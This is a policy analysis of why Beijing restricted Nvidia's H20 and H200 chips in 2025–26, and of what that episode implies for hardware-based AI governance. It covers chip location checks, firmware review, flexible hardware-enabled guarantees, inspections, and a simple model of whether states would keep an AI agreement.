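Bargaining could still explain some of the later changes. When Chinese customs blocked the H200 in January 2026, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group said Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls around Trump's planned April visit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought Beijing expected to win easier licensing terms because it saw how eager Washington was to sell AI chips. DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* reports both views. The first import approvals came about two weeks later, which would be consistent with bargaining. But in November, long after the planned visit, about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong.

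Beijing could also gain without striking a deal. Rhodium Group pointed out in July 2025 that if Washington allowed better chips into China as Chinese chips improved, Beijing could get better American chips by supporting its own chip industry. Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200 to China in December, after Chinese companies had largely stopped buying the H20. The timing doesn't prove that Beijing's refusal of the H20 led to the approval, but the approval gave Chinese officials little reason to regret refusing.

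### Lutnick's remarks

Lutnick explained the administration's reasons for allowing H20 sales in a CNBC interview on 15 July. He said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that the H20 was about "fourth best". He said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

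The Financial Times later reported, in a passage Arpu quotes, that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and that policymakers then looked for ways to stop companies from buying the H20. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the regulators' decisions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements*. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* reports that three agencies intensified their existing push for Chinese chips, which would mean that the remarks strengthened the policy but did not start it.

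Other American officials made similar remarks. On the same day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States needed to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Geopolitechs noted that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after comments by Lutnick and Bessent.

The immediate official reaction was mild. Geopolitechs' *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing* reports that two days after the interview, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao told Huang he hoped Nvidia would keep providing "high-quality and reliable products and services" to Chinese customers. In a statement the next day, the ministry criticised Washington's "zero-sum mentality", but its strongest complaint was about American rules against Huawei's chips. Officials often hide their anger, so the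 mild reaction is only weak evidence against the Financial Times report.

Offence might explain why the CAC acted in July 2025, but it hardly explains why Beijing was still holding back a much better chip 16 months after the interview.

Lutnick's remarks could also have influenced policy without offending anyone. He had said on television that Washington was selling chips to keep Chinese developers dependent. An official responsible for technological self-reliance had good reason to resist that plan, however politely Lutnick described it. Many Chinese commentators focused on the strategy. Hu, the former Global Times editor, saw the H20's return as a response to the growing strength of companies such as Huawei, according to ThePrint. A popular hashtag on the social network Weibo linked the renewed sales to delays in China's own chip development. Wang and Delach found a warning in a July 2025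 People's Daily interview that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers.

Trump's demand for 15 per cent of Nvidia's China revenue may have caused further resentment. According to the Reuters column in The Daily Star, Xi was likely to dislike an arrangement in which leading Chinese companies indirectly paid the US government. The demand became public around 10 August, after the summons, so it could not have prompted that step, though it could have hardened the guidance to companies.

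### Several motives and several agencies

The three agencies in the Financial Times report were the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which looks after Chinese manufacturers. They have different responsibilities, so they could support the same pressure on Nvidia for different reasons. A security accusation would also help Huawei win customers, and Chinese negotiators could later offer to drop it.

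The report did not name the commerce ministry, whose minister, Wang, had welcomed Huang two weeks before the summons. This may mean that the agencies disagreed. Triolo said in the Financial Times' *China claims Nvidia built backdoor into H20 chip designed for Chinese market* (2025) that "strong factions on both sides of the Pacific" disliked the renewed sales, and that the objection in China was that the H20 would slow the move to an alternative to Nvidia's technology. But a commerce minister's job includes being friendly to foreign investors, so Wang could have welcomed Huang while knowing that another agency was about to question Nvidia.

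Chen first read the summons as a political signal, mainly for a domestic audience, and expected H20 sales to remain strong. The collapse in sales suggests that officials wanted more than a signal, either from the start or soon afterwards.

Industrial policy best explains the pressure as a whole, because it accounts for the treatment of both the H20 and the H200 and for why the restrictions lasted. Beijing probably did want to avoid depending on Washington, and this was a large part of why it supported Chinese chipmakers. It may also have feared tracking or remote shutdown, but that fear explains the wording and timing of the summons better than it explains the later decisions. Lutnick's remarks probably helped officials who already wanted to restrict Nvidia win the argument.

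### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful documents would be the CAC's questions to Nvidia and the company's answers. The regulator probably wanted to know whether the H20 was safe if it asked for source code and detailed test results, but the meeting was more likely a political gesture if it accepted general assurances. Any Chinese laboratory's tests of the chip would also help. The full text of the guidance to companies might show whether officials gave the same reasons in private as in public, and records of the Stockholm talks could show whether He's team ever offered to drop the accusation in return for a concession.

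Beijing is unlikely to release any of these soon, but its future decisions may help to show its motives. If the Chip Security Act becomes law and Beijing rejects chips with mandatory location checks but imports similar chips without them, the security explanation will become much stronger. If imports rise and fall with the output of Chinese chip factories, regardless of what Congress does, industrial policy will look more important. A release of the H200s in Hong Kong soon after Washington loosened its memory controls would suggest that Beijing was bargaining. It is harder to test whether Beijing acted because Lutnick's remarks offended it, since only people who heard the leaders discuss the remarks can say how much they mattered.

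## What the episode implies for governing AI through hardware

Some American analysts treat China's rejection of the H20 as a warning against building checks into AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the episode an early example of how "embedded security features" can provoke a backlash. But nobody has shown that the H20 contained a tracking or shutdown function, so Beijing was reacting to a suspicion and to a bill that had not passed. Whether a similar reaction could defeat other hardware checks depends on their purpose, because only some need China's consent.

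### Which checks need China's consent

The United States can look for smuggled chips without asking China. If Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, a location check requires Nvidia and the data centre to cooperate and the Malaysian government at least to tolerate it. In the letter *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act asked the Commerce Department to begin some of the bill's measures without waiting for Congress.

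CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concluded that location checks would cost a significant but manageable amount, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It favoured timed network messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also warned of serious shortcomings that the debate had neglected.

The H20 is weak evidence about this use, because Nvidia made it for legal sale in China. Beijing can retaliate by refusing chips, but only those that Washington allows it to buy. In 2025 the CAC used a bill aimed at smuggling as grounds for a complaint about the H20, a legal product. A check that works without China's consent may therefore still reduce Nvidia's sales there.

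China's consent matters much more if Washington wants to attach conditions to chips sold openly in China. For example, Washington might allow sales of better chips on condition that an owner never connects more than a certain number of them, and use the hardware to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by RAND researchers, argues that checking how exported chips are used could replace some country-wide bans and let American companies sell more.

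Beijing can in practice veto such sales, since customs officers can stop the chips and the CAC can tell companies not to buy them. Hardware was only part of the problem in the H20 episode, because in August 2025 Chinese officials also objected to the information Nvidia was requesting from buyers to show to the US government. Conditions that companies met by filling in forms would therefore have faced some of the same resistance as a function in the chip.

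A country-level location check would be of little use for these sales, because the chips are allowed to be in China. Washington would want to know who was using them and for what, which is more sensitive information than their location. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, warns that even precise location data could create severe security problems for organisations such as armed forces.

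An international agreement on AI, and any system for checking compliance with it, would need China's active participation. China and the United States might agree, for example, to test the most powerful models for certain dangers before releasing them, and each would want to check that the other complied. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that does not represent UN policy, points out that few players control the necessary computing technology, so a system of checks would need the support of only a small number.

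The American proposals of 2025 would have let Americans check chips in foreign hands without letting Chinese officials check chips in American data centres. China's reaction is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a deal that bound both sides. But it suggests that any such deal would be difficult, because China would have to trust equipment from the country it was trying to restrain.

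### The argument that compulsory checks defeat themselves

Opponents of the Chip Security Act fear that mandatory checks would eventually reduce the number of chips the United States can check. They argue that because the proposal alone gave Beijing grounds to reject the H20, a law would give the same grounds to any government that distrusts Washington. American companies would lose sales to Chinese chipmakers, which would have more money to improve their products. More of the world's AI would then run on chips that American law doesn't cover.

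Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, predicted in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies "would market their products as tracking-free". John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that rushed requirements could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies" (SIA, 2026). According to CSIS, Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

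The argument is weakest where it links the bill to Beijing's rejection of the H20. The bill gave Beijing a justification for rejecting the chip, but it may not have caused the rejection. Beijing wanted to support its own chipmakers anyway, and it later held back most H200s while the bill was still stalled in Congress.

Lost Chinese sales would also cost Nvidia fairly little at first, because Washington doesn't allow most of the chips the bill covers into China, and licensed sales there had become a very small part of the company's revenue. Nvidia could lose much more if customers elsewhere stopped buying its chips.

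CSIS's best evidence about other buyers is that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had backed out of or reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. Friendly governments can evidently dislike American control enough to rethink a large order, although CSIS also lists rising costs among their reasons.

The Clipper chip is another precedent. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. But companies that want to train leading AI models have far less choice than phone customers in the 1990s, who could easily buy a phone without a Clipper chip, or buyers of fighter jets, which European companies also make.

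Chinese chips were still well behind American ones in 2026. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, quoted McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, reports that people who work with Huawei's chips described them as roughly two generations behind, so developers of leading Chinese models still relied largely on foreign chips.

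A compulsory check is unlikely to send many buyers to Huawei soon, though it might over a decade. The damage from that shift would depend on what Washington wanted the check to do. If Chinese companies no longer wanted Nvidia's chips, smuggling would mostly stop and there would be little for the checks to detect. But Washington could no longer influence Chinese developers by attaching conditions to U.S. chips, and an international agreement would depend more on Huawei's cooperation.

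### How small a risk can deter a buyer

A simple calculation shows how a modest suspicion can outweigh a real commercial advantage. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a Chinese cloud company would gain $20 million over five years by choosing a foreign chip instead of a domestic one, but would lose $400 million if a foreign government shut the chips down. If *p* is the probability of a shutdown, as the company sees it, the foreign chip is worth buying only if

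$20 million > *p* × $400 million, so *p* must be below 20/400, or 5 per cent.

A risk of 5 per cent over five years is about 1 per cent a year. The company could reach the 5 per cent figure without proof of a kill switch if it thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the chip had one and a 20 per cent chance that Washington would use it (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05).

The threshold changes with the company's alternatives, as these further invented cases show.

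| Invented case | Gain from the foreign chip | Loss in a shutdown | Risk that deters the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $20 million | $400 million | Above 5% |
| The foreign chip is far better than the domestic one | $60 million | $400 million | Above 15% |
| The company uses domestic chips for half its work | $10 million | $100 million | Above 10% |

In the last case, the company gives up half the gain but cuts the possible loss by three quarters, because its domestic chips keep the most important services running. Officials who feared a shutdown might therefore have refused the H20 but accepted a limited number of the much better H200s, although industrial policy explains those decisions more directly.

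A government may also judge the risk of a shutdown differently from a company. Each company counts only its own losses, but a shutdown would probably happen in a crisis and hit many companies at once, so Beijing could reasonably want to block a purchase that made sense for the buyer.

The $400 million loss does not apply to a location check that cannot stop the chip. If revealing the chip's location could cost the company at most $10 million, the company would still buy the foreign chip even if it were certain to lose that much.

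### How the bill's supporters reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it calls for harmless checks of this kind. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety lobbying group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This wording should reassure buyers more than the bill as introduced, which required officials to study ways of modifying smuggled chips.

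CAIS Action Fund goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes means only that the bill doesn't require them, so a later law could still do so. The group also says that the chip's owner would control the location software. That would suit an honest owner, but it would also let a smuggler turn the software off.

Flynn complained in March 2026 that the latest version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what tasks a chip was running. His worry about where the requirements might lead was reasonable, because a foreign company might accept a check of which country its chips were in but refuse to disclose what it was running on them.

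Another supporter gave Chinese owners of H20s a more specific reason to worry. On 18 July 2025, thirteen days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that a firmware update should in principle make it possible to locate chips Nvidia had already exported. It cited a working demonstration on an H100, which a small team had built in a few weeks. The think tank wanted to catch smugglers, but a similar update might have located H20s in China if their owners had installed it.

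The supporters' best commercial argument is that location checks could increase sales outside China by letting honest buyers in countries with a smuggling problem get more American chips. Without the checks, CAIS Action Fund argues, Washington must either restrict exports to those countries or let the smuggling continue. Both policies help China, since restrictions encourage other countries to look for Chinese suppliers.

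Nvidia began to test this argument with its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool is meant to support audits by BIS, so buyers know the information may reach the US government. If they keep ordering, it will be hard to argue that location checks drive customers away in the short term. But they may accept the checks only because nobody else sells a comparable chip, and could leave once somebody does.

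CSIS is closer to the supporters than its warnings suggest. It recommends voluntary checks, with easier access to American technology for companies that accept them. A buyer's ability to refuse the checks would depend on how many chips it could get without them.

### Firmware that both sides can read

A buyer's fear also depends on what the buyer can find out about the chip. In the invented example, a buyer who put the risk of a shutdown at 8 per cent would expect to lose $32 million from shutdowns, more than the $20 million it gained from the foreign chip. If an inspection lowered that estimate to 3 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $12 million and the purchase would be worth making, even if the inspection did not prove that the chip had no backdoor.

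Researchers who study AI agreements face a similar problem, because a government will not let a rival monitor its data centres without confirming that the equipment does nothing else. They have proposed several designs that the country under inspection could examine itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the field as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

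The manufacturer could publish its firmware, or let experts from both countries review it together and confirm that the chip runs the code they reviewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two sides go through every design decision and take apart some components to compare them with the manufacturer's documents. It also recommends that companies publish existing firmware components, such as the firmware for the processor that manages Nvidia's chips.

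Such a review could have given the CAC good evidence about whether the H20's firmware contained a location or licence check. Reviewing every later update too would have eased much of the worry that Nvidia might add one after the sale. The reviewers would have learned much less about hidden circuits, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved problem.

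Firmware review is fairly mature. Open designs for small security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist, although Baker and colleagues still listed their adoption in leading AI chips as future work. In 2025, Nvidia could have offered the CAC a private review of its existing firmware without waiting for an open design, but it would have had to trust the regulator with valuable code.

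### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place a second processor, which Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything else. It would have access to all the data and instructions going to and from the chip, and could sign statements about them. For instance, it could certify that a developer had used less than an agreed amount of computation to train a model, without revealing the model or the exact amount. The design would be open, so every government involved could examine it.

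Both processors would sit inside a sealed enclosure. If someone tried to open it, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign statements. The mechanism could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Governments could use FlexHEGs just to verify what a chip had done, or also to enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues argue that the verification-only version would give states no new coercive power. In the enforcing version, several governments would have to sign any change to the rules.

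A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would have given the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) much more assurance than a promise from Nvidia. Every outside command would have had to pass through the device, which Chinese engineers could have examined and programmed to reject commands they did not recognise. They would still have had to worry about a timer hidden in the AI chip itself, which would need no outside command.

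One suggested feature would have revived the fear of a shutdown by having the guarantee processor block the chip unless it received new firmware regularly, for example every three months. The updates would keep the rules and security current. Requiring both Beijing and Washington to sign each update would prevent either from imposing a new rule alone, but it would also let either shut down the chips by refusing to sign. China could insist that its chips keep running on old firmware, but that would make new rules and security fixes easier to avoid.

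Petrie and colleagues also describe a possible route to adoption that Beijing would probably dislike. Washington would use export controls to require the technology in data centres in certain countries, which would help create the initial demand, and governments would later adapt it for an international agreement. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the US would impose the controls but no agreement would follow.

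FlexHEGs are the least mature of these designs, and Nvidia could not have offered one with the H20. Petrie and colleagues thought it could take several years to achieve the necessary physical security and develop the software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses less demanding options, including adding parts to existing chips and implementing the guarantees on a server's network card. Early versions would probably be less secure.

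### Monitoring devices outside the chip

Governments could put a monitoring device beside the AI chip instead of adding a function to the chip itself. Harack and colleagues think this would avoid much of the difficulty of proving that a new chip function has no secret purpose. The device could be simple enough to make with older manufacturing methods, in a factory that both sides inspect or run together.

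One version is a network tap, which records the data that passes between chips. The tap would calculate a short digital fingerprint of each record and send only the fingerprint to the other government, while the data centre's operator would keep the data. Later, the operator would feed the data into computers at a neutral site that both governments had helped to build and secure. Software there would check the data against the fingerprints, so that the operator could not substitute different data, and test whether the work had followed the rules. Only the result would leave the site.

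In another version, inspectors would use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips had done, compare the estimate with what the operator had declared, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it produced the same results. If the chips had used far more power than the declared work required, the operator might be hiding other work.

Either device could have monitored H20s without any change to the chip, and Chinese engineers could have helped build it. But for the CAC's purposes, the devices would have added little to ordinary network monitoring, and neither could have prevented a hidden circuit from stopping the chip. The monitoring can also create security risks. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a running AI model, although they think combined readings from many chips would be safe.

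Estimates of how soon these devices could be ready depend on how much governments would trust them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some devices in as little as several months. But they expect that governments would be able to verify compliance with rules about computation across whole data centres only after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress.

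### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors can check some things without any new electronics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, describes in its *Summary* (2026) how inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors could identify a chip even more simply by sticking glitter to it and photographing the pattern.

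Of these methods, inspection has the best historical record. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had a 500-page verification protocol. Harack and colleagues argue that a data centre would be less sensitive than a missile site, because an inspector walking through it would see the building and hardware but none of the data.

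The main limitation of physical inspection is that, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces by which an inspector could tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Frequent inspections of all the millions of AI chips would also be impractical. Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting each data centre thoroughly once and then making smaller or random visits.

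Inspections would not have helped the CAC find out what Nvidia had put inside the H20, and Beijing might have found American inspectors at Alibaba harder to accept than a location check. Inspections would be more useful in third countries, particularly at data centres that are not connected to the internet.

### Prospects for an agreement with China

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and four include kill switches, which Chinese state media had accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20. Under such an agreement, China could share control of the switches, but it would also have to accept them on chips in its own data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

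Koopmanschap and Barten found that hidden chips would be the hardest problem. They estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Public information is also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.

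An agreement to govern AI through hardware would have to track new chips from the factory, including Huawei's. If Beijing's pressure on Nvidia helps Huawei grow, China will hold more of the information the agreement needs. American export controls cannot make Huawei add a function to its chips, so Washington would have to negotiate for it.

Some prominent Chinese researchers support verification in principle. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from a meeting in Venice that highlighted the need for verification. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed it, as did Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

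These scientists do not speak for the CAC, and supporting verification in general does not mean accepting an American verification function in American chips. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, published a much more hostile view of the Chip Security Act in August 2025. *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025) connected the bill with the H20 accusations and treated both as causes for concern. A Chinese official could, without contradiction, reject checks that Washington imposes and accept ones that the two countries design together.

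Whether either government would keep to an agreement depends on what it could gain by cheating. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement holds if a government that cheats has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race to dominate AI, the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning would be less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power.

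A rough calculation shows why those values are near the limit. Suppose each government values the present balance at 1, winning at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. The expected value of cheating is then 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the cheater's chance of winning from 75 to 90 per cent, that value would rise to about 1.2 and cheating would be the better choice. If quick detection cut the chance to 60 per cent, the value would fall to 0.81, and the government would do better to keep the agreement even if nobody could switch off its chips.
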